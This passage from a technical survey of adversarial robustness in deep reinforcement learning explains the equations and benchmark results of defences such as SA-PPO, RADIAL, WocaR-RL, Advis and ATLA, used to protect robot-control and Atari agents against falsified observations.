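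DDPG needs an extra step because its policy outputs one definite action. Two such policies have a distance of 1 whenever their actions differ at all, however slightly. Zhang and colleagues got around this by imagining that the agent adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every action. For small changes, the distance between the noisy policies is proportional to the distance between the actions, so SA-DDPG penalises

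$$\mathcal R_{DDPG}=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac1\sigma\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\big\|\pi(s)-\pi(\hat s)\big\|_2$$

The $\pi$ under the square root is the number 3.14. The factor in front is twice what the usual definition of the distance gives, but this doesn't matter because the weight $\kappa$ multiplies the whole expression.

For DQN, the aim is to keep the preferred action $a^*$ on top for every observation in the budget. SA-DQN uses the penalty

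$$\mathcal R_{DQN}=\sum_s\max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\max_{a\ne a^*}\big[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\big],\;-c\Big\}$$

where $c$ is a small positive number. In the earlier Pong example, "down" led "up" by 0.02 and an attacker with a budget of 1/255 could shift the gap by 0.11. "Up" would then lead by 0.09, and that is the penalty. It stops falling once "down" leads by at least $c$ whatever the attacker shows.

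Training could reduce this penalty by exaggerating how far the Q-value of "down" exceeds the others, or by making the Q-values less sensitive to the pixels. The ordinary DQN loss discourages exaggeration because it pulls the Q-values towards the returns the agent can expect. When two actions are almost equally good, the DQN loss and the penalty conflict unless the network becomes much less sensitive to the pixels.

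### Finding the worst observation

Each of these penalties contains a maximum over all observations in the budget, and nobody can compute it exactly for a network of realistic size. Zhang and colleagues approximated it in two ways, one of which can only underestimate the maximum, while the other can only overestimate it. A small network shows the difference. It takes one input $x$, has two hidden neurons, and outputs the mean torque $\mu$ for a motor:

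$$h_1=\max(0,\,2x-0.5),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x-0.5),\qquad \mu=h_1-2h_2$$

Suppose the true observation is $x=0.5$ and the budget is 0.1, so the attacker can show anything from 0.4 to 0.6. At $x=0.5$ the policy outputs a torque of 0.5. As $x$ rises above 0.5, the effects of the two neurons cancel out and the torque stays at 0.5. Below $x=0.5$ only $h_1$ responds, and the torque falls to 0.3 at $x=0.4$. The attacker can therefore change the torque by at most 0.2.

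One approach is to search with gradient steps. As in the MAD attack, the gradient is zero at the true observation, so the search needs random noise to get started. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds this noise, $\xi$, to each step:

$$\hat s^{\,k+1}=\Pi\Big(\hat s^{\,k}+\eta\,\nabla\mathcal R(\hat s^{\,k})+\sqrt{2\eta/\beta}\;\xi\Big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\beta$ controls the amount of noise. In the small network, noise that moves the search to 0.49 puts it where the gradient leads to 0.4, the worst observation. Noise that moves it to 0.51 leaves it where the gradient is still zero, and a search that ended there would find no change. Training on this estimate can therefore leave a weakness that the search missed. Zhang and colleagues used ten steps per observation, although a coding error discovered in 2026 made their search weaker than they intended.

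Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, added a search called power iteration. It takes a tiny random step away from the true observation, computes the gradient there, and moves to the edge of the perturbation budget in the direction of the gradient's signs. In their comparison, one iteration gave a better estimate than ten steps of SGLD.

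The other approach is to compute a limit that the output can't exceed. The cheapest version, interval bound propagation, passes a lowest and a highest value through the network one layer at a time:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Input $x$ | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Neuron $h_1$ | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Neuron $h_2$ | 0 | 0.1 |
| Output $\mu$ from the intervals | 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.1 | 0.7 − 2 × 0 = 0.7 |
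| True range of $\mu$ | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The interval is three times as wide as the true range because interval arithmetic doesn't keep track of the fact that both neurons receive the same input. To get an output of 0.1, $h_1$ would need an input of 0.4 while $h_2$ had an input of 0.6. The network's output therefore seems able to change by 0.4 when it can change by only 0.2, so with a standard deviation of 0.2, the PPO penalty is 2 instead of 0.5.

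Convex relaxation gives tighter limits by keeping track of how each neuron depends on the input. It replaces the bent line that describes a neuron's output with a convex region around it. For $h_2$, the region is a triangle:

$$h_2\ge 0,\qquad h_2\ge x-0.5,\qquad h_2\le\tfrac12(x-0.4)$$

Since $h_1=2x-0.5$ throughout this range, substituting the limits on $h_2$ gives

$$\mu\;\ge\;(2x-0.5)-(x-0.4)=x-0.1\;\ge\;0.3,\qquad \mu\;\le\;(2x-0.5)-2(x-0.5)=0.5$$

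Here the computed range is the true range. In larger networks the computed range is usually wider, because the slack in each neuron's region adds up over the layers. But the real maximum can never be higher than the computed one, so training that lowers the computed one also limits the real one. However, the penalty may include changes that no attacker could cause. Zhang and colleagues combined interval bounds with a tighter calculation that works backwards through the network, which takes a few times as long as running the network once.

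### How well the penalty worked in the original tests

Zhang and colleagues trained SA-PPO on the same MuJoCo robots and with the same PPO settings as their undefended agents. Each cell gives the return without an attack, then the return under the most damaging of five attacks.

| Robot and budget | PPO | SA-PPO with SGLD | SA-PPO with convex relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,168 / 734 | 3,523 / 1,403 | 3,704 / 1,224 |
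| Walker2d, 0.05 | 4,620 / 914 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 4,487 / 2,076 |
| Humanoid, 0.075 | 5,271 / 884 | 6,624 / 6,074 | 6,401 / 4,690 |

The penalty raised the return under attack in every case, and it reduced the return without an attacker only slightly or not at all. On Humanoid, the return without an attacker went up. Humanoid's observation has 376 numbers and agents often struggle to learn the task, so a smoother policy may be easier to train. These figures are for individual agents, but Zhang and colleagues also trained at least 15 agents per method and found that SA-PPO agents were generally more robust.

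Protection was still far from complete on two of the robots. The Hopper agents lost about 60% or more of their return under the strongest attack. The tests didn't include SA-RL because it didn't exist yet.

The gains were similar with DDPG. On Ant, the median agent from 11 training runs with convex relaxation earned a return of 1,820 under the strongest attack, compared with 142 for an ordinary agent. On a pole-balancing task, the agent trained with convex relaxation kept its full return of 1,000, while the ordinary agent's fell to 92.

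The Atari results were the most striking. Under ten-step PGD with a budget of 1/255, which had cost ordinary DQN agents every point of Pong, SA-DQN agents scored 21, the maximum, with either way of estimating the worst observation. On the other games, convex relaxation did better:

| Game | DQN | SA-DQN with PGD | SA-DQN with convex relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 / −21 | 21 / 21 | 21 / 21 |
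| Freeway | 34 / 0 | 33.9 / 23.7 | 30 / 30 |
| Bank Heist | 1,308 / 56 | 1,245 / 1,006 | 1,235 / 1,232 |

On Freeway, complete resistance to this attack reduced clean return by 4 points. Increasing the attack from ten steps to 50 did not further lower the scores of the agents trained with convex relaxation, which suggests that they didn't resist it just because the ten-step search was too short. In Pong, the bounds proved that no perturbation within the budget could have changed any of the agent's actions in the test games.

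The Atari budget is a single brightness level, but the MuJoCo budgets are large enough to make one physical situation look like a noticeably different one. This may explain much of the contrast between Pong and Hopper, because a smooth policy has to take similar actions in situations that look alike, even when they require different ones.

### RADIAL: penalising only harmful changes

If a false observation makes a robot choose a slightly better action, the SA penalty is the same as for an equally large change for the worse. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2021) introduced RADIAL, which takes account of whether a change does harm.

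It relies on the advantage $A$, which is PPO's estimate of how much better an action turned out than the policy's average. As Andam and colleagues describe the method, RADIAL first computes bounds on the policy's output. It then works out a worst-case probability for each action the agent took. An action with a positive advantage gets the lowest probability that the bounds allow, and any other action gets the highest. The loss is PPO's own, with these probabilities in place of the ordinary ones:

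$$\mathcal L^{RADIAL}=-\,\mathbb E_t\Big[\min\big(r_t^{wc}A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(r_t^{wc},\,1\pm\epsilon_{clip})\,A_t\big)\Big],\qquad r_t^{wc}=\frac{\pi^{wc}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{old}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

For a normal distribution, an attacker makes an action least likely by moving the mean as far from it as possible. The small network above has a mean torque of 0.5, which can fall to 0.3 under attack. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.2, and the agent chose a torque of 0.6 that turned out well. Moving the mean to 0.3 reduces the probability density at 0.6 to 37% of its value without the attack. RADIAL trains the policy to increase this worst-case probability.

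Now suppose a torque of 0.6 turned out badly. The attacker would want to move the mean towards 0.6, but the mean is already at 0.5, the closest value it can reach. The worst-case loss for this action is therefore the same as the ordinary loss. The SA penalty would be 0.5 in both cases.

The advantage is only an estimate and, like the critic in Robust Sarsa, it doesn't account for attacks after the current action. RADIAL can therefore miss a series of errors that are each harmless on their own, such as the steps that take the robot in the earlier example over the cliff.

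### WocaR-RL: estimating the return if the attack continues

WocaR-RL (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning), from *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022), addresses this by also learning a worst-case Q-value, written $\underline Q$. This is the expected return if the agent takes an action and an attacker interferes at every step from then on.

The agent can learn these values without ever facing an attacker. Bounds on the policy's output show which actions an attacker could bring about in each state, a set called $\mathcal A_{adv}$. For every recorded step, the program trains a network to match the target

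$$y_t=r_t+\gamma\min_{\hat a\in\mathcal A_{adv}(s_{t+1},\pi)}\underline Q(s_{t+1},\hat a)$$

and uses 50 steps of projected gradient descent to find the worst action in the set. Near the cliff, the value of a fall gets into the target for the last step before the edge, then into the target for the step before that, and so on back to where the robot stands. The worst-case Q-value of the starting position is therefore low if the attacker can bring about every step along the way.

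The policy then learns to favour actions with a high worst-case Q-value as well as a high ordinary advantage. WocaR-RL also includes an SA penalty, but gives more weight to states in which a wrong action could be disastrous. The weight is

$$w(s)=V(s)-\min_a\underline Q(s,a)$$

Like Lin and colleagues' timing rule, it identifies the moments when the choice of action matters most, such as when the ball in Pong is about to reach the paddle.

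The method depends on how accurate the second critic is. The critic learns only from unattacked play but has to judge actions the agent rarely takes, in states it may never have visited. Loose bounds also make the estimates too pessimistic, because they include actions that no attacker could cause.

### Why the terms work better together

Researchers had noticed that RADIAL and WocaR-RL agents became more robust when training also included the SA penalty. Andam and colleagues looked for a common explanation. They started from an inequality that limits the difference in return between any two policies, which was published in 2017 for another purpose. It contains a function of the state that can be chosen freely. They applied the inequality to a policy $\pi$ and the same policy under the worst attack, $\pi^{wc}$.

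If the function is zero everywhere, the result is the corrected SA bound. If it is the ordinary value function, the result is

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^{wc})\;\le\;-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{s\sim\pi,\;a\sim\pi^{wc}}\big[A^\pi(s,a)\big]\;+\;\frac{2\gamma\max|A^\pi|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb E_{s\sim\pi}\big[D_{TV}(\pi,\pi^{wc})\big]$$

where $J$ is the expected discounted return. The expression before the plus sign is RADIAL's loss without the clipping, and the expression after it is the SA penalty.

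RADIAL needs the SA penalty because its own loss accounts for what an attacker could make the agent do only in states that the agent visits when nobody interferes. A robot under attack soon leaves those states. It may lean further than it ever did in training, and the recorded advantages don't measure what happens then. The SA penalty keeps the attacked agent's behaviour close to normal, so the agent stays nearer to states that its training experience covers.

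The corresponding bound for WocaR-RL is less helpful. It again has an SA term, and its other term is the method's own objective, written with the worst-case advantage $A_{wc}$ (the worst-case Q-value minus the average under attack):

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^{wc})\;\le\;-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{s\sim\pi,\;a\sim\pi}\big[A_{wc}(s,a)\big]\;+\;\frac{4\max|R|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb E_{s\sim\pi}\big[D_{TV}(\pi,\pi^{wc})\big]$$

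But by the performance difference lemma, the term with $A_{wc}$ equals minus the gap on the left. Adding the gap to both sides and dividing by two gives back the SA bound. The inequality is true, but it provides no separate reason to use the WocaR-RL objective.

A better one comes from another inequality in the same paper, which compares the worst-case return before and after a training update. It gives a lower bound on the improvement that rises when the policy chooses actions with a higher worst-case advantage and falls as the SA distance grows. This fits the intuition that better intended actions help an attacked agent only if the attacker can't replace them with very different ones.

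All these constants are about as large as the one in the SA bound, so the inequalities are useful for understanding which terms to combine but not for predicting how robust an agent will be. Andam and colleagues therefore tested the combinations on three robots. The table gives the lowest return under three kinds of learned attack: Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD.

| Training | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
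|---|---|---|---|
| SA penalty alone | 3,796 | 1,129 | 401 |
| RADIAL alone | 4,028 | 859 | 543 |
| RADIAL with SA penalty | 4,614 | 1,054 | 3,977 |
| WocaR-RL alone | −89 | 596 | 185 |
| WocaR-RL with SA penalty | 4,397 | 1,151 | 4,444 |

Adding the SA penalty helped both RADIAL and WocaR-RL on every robot. The Walker2d results are the best evidence that the SA penalty and RADIAL complement each other, since each failed there alone but together they kept a return of almost 4,000. On Hopper, RADIAL with the SA penalty did slightly worse than the SA penalty alone. "WocaR-RL alone" omits the weighted SA penalty that is part of the original method, so its poor results show how much that penalty matters and don't measure how well the original method performs.

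Each figure comes from a single agent, which the researchers picked from a range of training settings because it did best under attack. This makes every method look better to some extent, and small differences in the table may be due to chance.

### Setting a tolerance instead of a weight

All these methods need a weight for the robustness term, and researchers usually find it by training many agents with different values. The best weight may also change as the agent learns. Andam and colleagues proposed stating how much return the agent may lose, and letting training find the weight:

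$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi)-J(\pi^{wc})\le\eta\,|J(\pi_k)|$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the current policy, and $\eta=0.2$ means that an attack may cost up to 20% of its return. Nobody can measure the gap directly during training, so one of the bounds above takes its place. Call the value of that bound $C$. After each batch of experience, the program updates the weight $\lambda$:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\nu\,(C-\eta\,|J(\pi_k)|)\big)$$

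The weight $\lambda$ rises while the bound exceeds the tolerance and falls otherwise, at a speed set by $\nu$. The usual approach of keeping $\lambda$ fixed is a special case. This family of methods is called RaC, for "robustness as a constraint". RaC-SA uses the SA bound, and RaC-Radial uses the RADIAL bound. RaC-Mono replaces the tolerance with a requirement that the worst-case return not fall from one update to the next.

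The huge constants would normally outweigh the rest of the loss. To prevent this, the program rescales the gradient of the robustness term to match the length of the gradient of the return before applying $\lambda$. It also estimates the largest reward or advantage from recent experience, and omits terms that measure how much the policy changes between updates.

Compared with a fixed SA penalty, RaC-SA raised the lowest return under attack from 3,796 to 4,802 on HalfCheetah and from 401 to 3,866 on Walker2d, but was slightly worse on Hopper, at 1,074. RaC-Radial did better than RADIAL with a fixed SA penalty on Hopper (1,487) and Walker2d (4,644), but worse on HalfCheetah (3,728). RaC-Mono was about level with WocaR-RL plus the SA penalty on Hopper, better on HalfCheetah and much worse on Walker2d, at 1,603. Training took slightly longer, at 2.5 hours for RaC-SA compared with 2.2 for the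 fixed SA penalty.

However, the tolerance doesn't really limit the damage. If rewards are at most 1 and the agent earns the maximum return of 100, a tolerance of 20% allows a loss of 20. The SA bound stays below 20 only if the average distance is under 0.001, which an agent that has to react to what it sees can hardly achieve. The RaC-Radial agent for Hopper was trained with a 20% tolerance, but its return fell by 43% under attack, from 2,617 to 1,487.

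The tolerance $\eta$ must also be tuned. On HalfCheetah under the Robust Sarsa attack, RaC-Radial scored only 888 with a tolerance of 10%, compared with 4,680 at 20%. A tolerance of 50% was too lenient for RaC-SA on Hopper and Walker2d. In the experiments, 20% was the most consistent choice, and a setting that works across several tasks would still take less effort than searching for a new weight for each one.

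### Advis: estimating attacked returns from ordinary play

WocaR-RL looks several steps ahead but has to train an additional network. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* introduces Advis, which gets a similar estimate from experience PPO has already collected. It uses importance sampling, which estimates how one policy would perform from data collected by another.

The idea is to count some recorded episodes more than others. If the agent's actions in an episode are twice as likely under attack as they were in ordinary play, the episode counts double. If they are half as likely, it counts half. Advis takes the worst-case probabilities from RADIAL and multiplies the ratios over all steps up to step $t$:

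$$\rho_t=\prod_{k=0}^{t}\frac{\pi^{wc}(a_k\mid s_k)}{\pi_{old}(a_k\mid s_k)}$$

The weighted average of the recorded returns is then an estimate of the return under attack, $\hat J(\pi^{wc})$. Because the ratios multiply, a series of small disturbances can change the estimate a great deal, which RADIAL's step-by-step loss can't reflect. Andam and colleagues tried three ways of using the estimate in training:

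- maximise $\hat J(\pi^{wc})$ itself;
- minimise the squared difference between the clean return and $\hat J(\pi^{wc})$;
- penalise the difference only when the attacked return is the lower of the two.

None of the three was best on every robot.

The multiplication is also the method's main weakness. A ratio of 0.9 at each of 10 steps gives a weight of 0.35, but over 1,000 steps the weight is practically zero. If the ratios vary, one or two episodes can end up with nearly all the weight. Advis limits the problem by increasing the attack budget slowly, so that the ratios stay near 1 early in training, and by working with short stretches of an episode. It can also weight each reward only by the ratios up to that point and divide by the total weight of all $N$ recorded episodes:

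$$\hat J=\sum_t\gamma^t\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\rho_t(\tau_i)}{\sum_{j}\rho_t(\tau_j)}\;r_t^i$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the $i$-th recorded episode and $r_t^i$ its reward at step $t$. This version varied least in their tests.

Even so, the estimate is rough. RADIAL's formula picks a worst case for each action separately, so the resulting probabilities may not add up to 1, as a real policy's must. Weighting the data also can't account for outcomes that never occurred in it. If the robot didn't fall in any recorded episode, the estimate can't include the reward it would lose by falling.

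On each robot tested, Advis nevertheless had a higher worst return under the three kinds of learned attack than the SA penalty, RADIAL or WocaR-RL alone, and than two methods that train against a learned attacker. Its lowest returns were 4,111 on HalfCheetah, 1,569 on Hopper and 2,155 on Walker2d. With similar batch sizes, training took 1.7 hours, compared with 2.2 for the SA penalty. The Hopper agent's robustness came with a lower return when it was not attacked, 2,600 compared with 3,555 for the SA agent.

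The comparison left out combinations of methods, but the same researchers tested these on the same three robots in their paper on constrained training. RADIAL with the SA penalty kept more of its return than Advis on HalfCheetah (4,614) and Walker2d (3,977), though less on Hopper (1,054). Since Advis uses RADIAL's worst-case probabilities and experience from unattacked play, it might benefit from the SA penalty for the same reason RADIAL does.

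## What does training against a learned attacker add, and what does it cost?

A robustness penalty makes a policy less sensitive to its observations, but this isn't enough for some agents. The grid-world agent, whose route passed close to traps, needed a different route. It could learn one only if its training took into account what a persistent attacker would do.

WocaR-RL and Advis estimate this from ordinary play. Zhang and colleagues had already taken a more direct approach in 2021 by having the agent play against SA-RL, the attacker trained by reinforcement learning to lower the agent's return. The most harmful attack changes whenever the agent's policy does, so they trained the agent and the attacker together and called the method alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA).

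### How alternating training works

ATLA starts with two untrained networks, one for the agent and one for the attacker, and repeats four steps:

1. The agent plays while the attacker alters its observations. The program records the altered observations, the agent's actions and the rewards.
2. PPO updates the agent on this experience. The attacker's network stays the same.
3. The agent plays again under attack. This time the program records the true states, the perturbations and the rewards with their signs reversed.
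4. PPO updates the attacker, and the agent's network stays the same.

In the experiments, each side learned from one batch of experience before the other took its turn.

The program runs the simulator, so it could also train the agent on the true states in step 2. Zhang and colleagues found that this made the results worse. The agent will have to act on false observations, so it has to learn which actions earn reward when it sees them.

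### Why the agent needs a memory

While the attacker stays fixed, it affects the agent in the same way as a faulty sensor that reports observation $o$ in state $s$ with probability $\nu(o \mid s)$, which is why the best policy generally needs a memory. An agent that knew $\nu$ could keep a running estimate $b(s)$ of how likely it is to be in each state, and update it after every action $a$ and new reading $o$:

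$$b'(s') \;\propto\; \nu(o \mid s')\,\sum_s p(s' \mid s,a)\,b(s)$$

The sum predicts where the last action took the agent. The factor in front of it gives more weight to states that make the new reading likely. A policy that uses only the current reading can't use this prediction. An attacker that pushes the robot but leaves its observations alone doesn't cause this problem, because the agent still sees the true state.

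The three-state example shows how much the prediction can help. The agent earns 1 for moving on from $S_1$ and 1 for staying in $S_2$ or $S_3$, and the attacker can disguise any state as any other. Starting from $S_1$, a policy without memory can guarantee a return of only about 61. An agent that knows where it starts and remembers its own moves doesn't need the observations. It can move to $S_2$ and stay there, earning the full 100. A real robot can't rely on this for long, because small errors in its predicted position add up, but the attacker still can't alter what it remembers about its own actions.

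Computing the running estimate exactly is infeasible in a large problem. The recurrent network that Zhang and colleagues used instead, a long short-term memory (LSTM), learns what to remember. PPO works as before, except that the action probabilities $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ depend on the whole history of altered observations and actions:

$$h_t = (\tilde o_0, a_0, \tilde o_1, a_1, \ldots, \tilde o_t)$$

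### What the original tests found

Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents with each method and reported results for the agent with median robustness. Each cell below gives the return without an attack, then the lowest return under six kinds of attack, including SA-RL.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 5,687 / −872 | 7,117 / −660 |
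| PPO with memory | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,696 / −513 | 5,609 / −886 |
| SA penalty | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
| ATLA | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,417 / 2,170 |
| ATLA with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
| ATLA with memory and SA penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

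Adding memory without training under attack did little to protect the agent. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* describes recurrent networks as more resilient because they base each decision on a sequence of observations. That helps when an occasional observation is false, but these attackers falsify every one, and training without an attacker doesn't teach an agent to use its memory against one. Combined with ATLA, memory raised the lowest return on all four robots, by about 1,000 on Walker2d.

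ATLA with memory did much worse than the SA penalty on Ant, where the attacker has to learn to set all 111 numbers in each observation. If it learns slowly, the agent trains against a weak attacker, which may explain part of the gap. Zhang and colleagues instead argue that with so many inputs, a smoother network matters more than a better route.

Combining ATLA, memory and the SA penalty gave the highest return under attack on every robot. On Hopper, SA agents, which train without a learned attacker, did not match the ATLA agent at any penalty weight tested, and the largest weight cut the return without an attack to 1,436.

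*RobustRLlib*, a later benchmark by Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), trained 14 robust methods and their ordinary counterparts with five random seeds each, then tested them under random errors, systematic errors and attacks. ATLA with memory and the SA penalty did best when observations were disturbed, and also when actions were disturbed, though it was designed only for observations. But its score fell to less than half its normal level when several kinds of disturbance occurred together.

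### An attacker that chooses actions

PA-ATLA, from *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, replaces SA-RL with PA-AD, which learns only which direction to push the agent's action. On Ant, PA-AD chooses eight numbers at each step, one for each motor, instead of 111. The paper reports that PA-ATLA needs fewer training steps than ATLA. PA-AD needs the agent's weights, but developers training their own agent already have them.

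This comparison uses the ATLA agents with memory and the SA penalty. The three numbers are the returns without an attack, under the SA-RL attack and under the PA-AD attack.

| Robot | ATLA | PA-ATLA |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,291 / 1,772 / 1,232 | 3,449 / 1,529 / 2,521 |
| Walker2d | 3,842 / 3,663 / 1,224 | 4,178 / 3,450 / 2,248 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,157 / 5,058 / 2,576 | 6,289 / 4,872 / 3,840 |
| Ant | 5,359 / 3,765 / 220 | 5,469 / 3,694 / 2,986 |

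The ATLA agent for Ant had kept a return of 3,765 under every attack known in 2021, but PA-AD reduced that return to 220 with the same perturbation budget. Each type of agent also did better than the other against the attacker it had trained with. ATLA agents were slightly ahead under SA-RL on all four robots, and PA-ATLA agents were far ahead under PA-AD. Training against a learned attacker can therefore leave an agent vulnerable to other attacks, even if that attacker is optimal in theory.

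### Several attackers, and attacks linked across time

Alternating training can also cycle through the same policies. In the three-state example, the agent could learn to reverse a fixed attacker's signals, moving on when it sees $S_2$ and staying when it sees $S_1$. If the attacker then adapts, it shows $S_1$ truthfully and $S_2$ in the other two states. The agent's best reply is the policy that is best without an attacker, which the original attack defeats, and the cycle starts again. Each policy in this cycle earns 100 against the attacker it trained on and 0 against the next one.

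Game theory suggests keeping the old attackers. If training picks one of these two attackers at random at each step, the agent sees $S_1$ half the time and $S_2$ half the time, whatever state it is in. An agent without memory then does as well as it can by ignoring what it sees and staying with probability 0.9, which is the policy that guarantees a return of about 61 from $S_1$. The general procedure is known as the double-oracle method:

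1. Train a new agent against a random mixture of all the attackers so far.
2. Train a new attacker against a random mixture of all the agents so far.
3. Add both to the collection, and recompute the mixtures so that neither side could gain by changing its own.

In a small game, this ends at an equilibrium, where no new agent or attacker does better than the existing mixtures. With neural networks, every reply is approximate, so that guarantee is lost. The method also takes much more computation than ATLA because each new member of the collection needs its own training run. ATLA's small alternating updates may avoid the worst cycling, but the algorithm doesn't rule cycling out.

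A different refinement changes what the attacker may do. The usual budget limits each perturbation separately, so a position reading can be too high by the full $\epsilon$ at one step and too low by the full $\epsilon$ at the next. Many real sensor errors drift slowly instead. A second limit, $\bar\epsilon$, links each perturbation to the one before:

$$\|\delta_t\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \qquad \|\delta_t - \delta_{t-1}\|_\infty \le \bar\epsilon$$

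If $\bar\epsilon$ is a tenth of $\epsilon$, the error takes 20 steps to go from one extreme to the other. The attacker has fewer options, so an agent that could withstand every attack under the first limit could also withstand these, but agents trained in practice have no such guarantee. An agent with memory may learn to discount readings that change abruptly, but a slow drift looks much more like real movement. The attacker's best choice now also depends on its previous perturbation, so it has to observe that perturbation as well as the state.

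### How much longer training takes

Andam and colleagues timed the methods on HalfCheetah in 2026, training each agent for 2 million steps. The table gives total times as multiples of the time for ordinary PPO.

| Training | Total | Collecting experience | Updating networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| SA penalty | 1.9 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| ATLA | 2.1 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| PA-ATLA | 3.9 | 2.4 | 1.5 |

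Training with ATLA took only slightly longer than training with the SA penalty, and about as long as WocaR-RL. Training a second network roughly doubles the work, but computing bounds for the SA penalty is also slow. These ATLA agents had neither memory nor the SA penalty, so ATLA with both, the combination that did best in 2021, would take longer.

PA-ATLA took 1.8 times as long as ATLA. It saves training steps, but each step takes longer because the attacker has to compute a gradient through the agent's network before the agent can act. At these speeds, PA-ATLA would have to finish in about 55% as many steps to match ATLA's training time. A simulated step of HalfCheetah takes very little time. With a slow simulator or a real robot, the number of steps would matter more, and PA-ATLA might be faster overall.

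The number of steps also depends on the underlying algorithm. PPO discards its experience after each update, whereas SAC stores and reuses it. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) lists a robust PPO agent for Hopper that trained for 5 million steps and a robust SAC agent that trained for 500,000. The PPO agent's lowest return under attack was 1,528, and the SAC agent's was 2,947. On HalfCheetah, the PPO agent did better, with 2,839 to the SAC agent's 2,026, but it trained for five times as many steps.

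### What happens to the return without an attack

In the 2021 results, ATLA without memory lowered the clean return on all four robots, by between 14% and 30%. ATLA with memory had a higher clean return than PPO with memory on three robots and about the same on Ant. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) reported larger losses. Training agents to maximise their return under the strongest attacker lowered clean return by 32% on Hopper and by 72% on HalfCheetah.

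They argue that the two goals don't have to conflict. If every false observation within the budget has the same best action as the true one, the policy that is optimal without an attacker still takes the right action under attack, so it is optimal in both cases. On this view, the problem is that training by gradient steps doesn't find that policy. Their proof guarantees only that training approaches a policy that small changes can't improve, and there may be many such policies.

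Training only on the return under attack can leave an agent stuck with a poor policy. A robot that shuffles forward slowly gets little reward, but false observations hardly affect it. One that has just learned to run gets much more reward until an attacker makes it fall. Every path from shuffling to robust running may therefore pass through policies that score worse under attack than shuffling does, and gradient steps won't get past them. Li and colleagues found that even in a problem with two states and two actions, about a third of starting policies got stuck at a poor solution.

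The proposed remedy, BARPO (bilevel adversarially robust policy optimisation), trains the agent under a weaker attack. Like MAD, the attacker changes the policy's output as much as it can, without trying to minimise the return. The full version, BAR-PPO, also includes the ordinary PPO objective. The table gives the clean return, then the lowest return under six kinds of attack.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
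|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,081 / 79 | 4,662 / 336 | 5,048 / −213 | 5,381 / −3,107 |
| Strongest attacker | 2,101 / 1,001 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 1,709 / 1,648 |
| SA penalty | 3,518 / 1,286 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 5,367 / 2,355 |
| BAR-PPO | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

BAR-PPO beat training against the strongest attacker on both measures on every robot. This is good evidence that most of the clean return lost by training against the strongest attacker was avoidable. Li and colleagues also report robustness as the share of return that an attack removes. On Ant, the agent trained against the strongest attacker lost only about 4%, but its return was low even without an attack, and its return under attack was well below BAR-PPO's.

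The theoretical case for the weaker attack is less convincing. Li and colleagues prove that an attack found by gradient descent on the agent's return does damage at least proportional to the change it causes in the policy. BARPO's attacker instead searches for the largest change in the policy, and the theorem doesn't show that this change is harmful. The change MAD caused on Walker2d wasn't.

The SA penalty avoids most of this problem because the agent plays without an attacker. In 2020 it raised clean return on Humanoid, and in the table above it lowered clean return by at most about 5%. In the 2021 results, however, the same penalty with the same perturbation budgets lowered clean return by 25% on Ant and 49% on HalfCheetah. Part of the difference comes from the agents used for comparison. The ordinary HalfCheetah agent scored 7,117 in 2021 but only 5,048 in the study by Li and colleagues,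 so the baseline there was lower. The penalty seems most likely to help where ordinary training struggles, as on Humanoid, and to lower clean return most where the ordinary agent is already very good or the penalty is heavily weighted.

Some loss may be unavoidable even with perfect training. The argument that the goals agree requires the best action to be exactly the same for every observation within the budget. That is plausible for Pong, which has three distinct moves and a budget of one brightness level. It is much less plausible for a walking robot, whose best torque usually changes at least slightly with every change in its joint angles. All four robots in these experiments have continuous actions. The loss is even clearer for the car with an inexact GPS reading, because the longer route that keeps it clear of walls takes more time whether or not anyone attacks.

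## What can be filtered or guaranteed while the agent is running?

All the training methods described so far change the policy, and several lower its return when nobody attacks. A developer can instead leave a well-trained policy unchanged and add a filter that repairs altered observations before the policy receives them. A developer can also add random noise to the observations, which makes it possible to prove that an attacker who can alter them only by a limited amount can't push the return below a certain level.

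### Detecting and repairing altered observations

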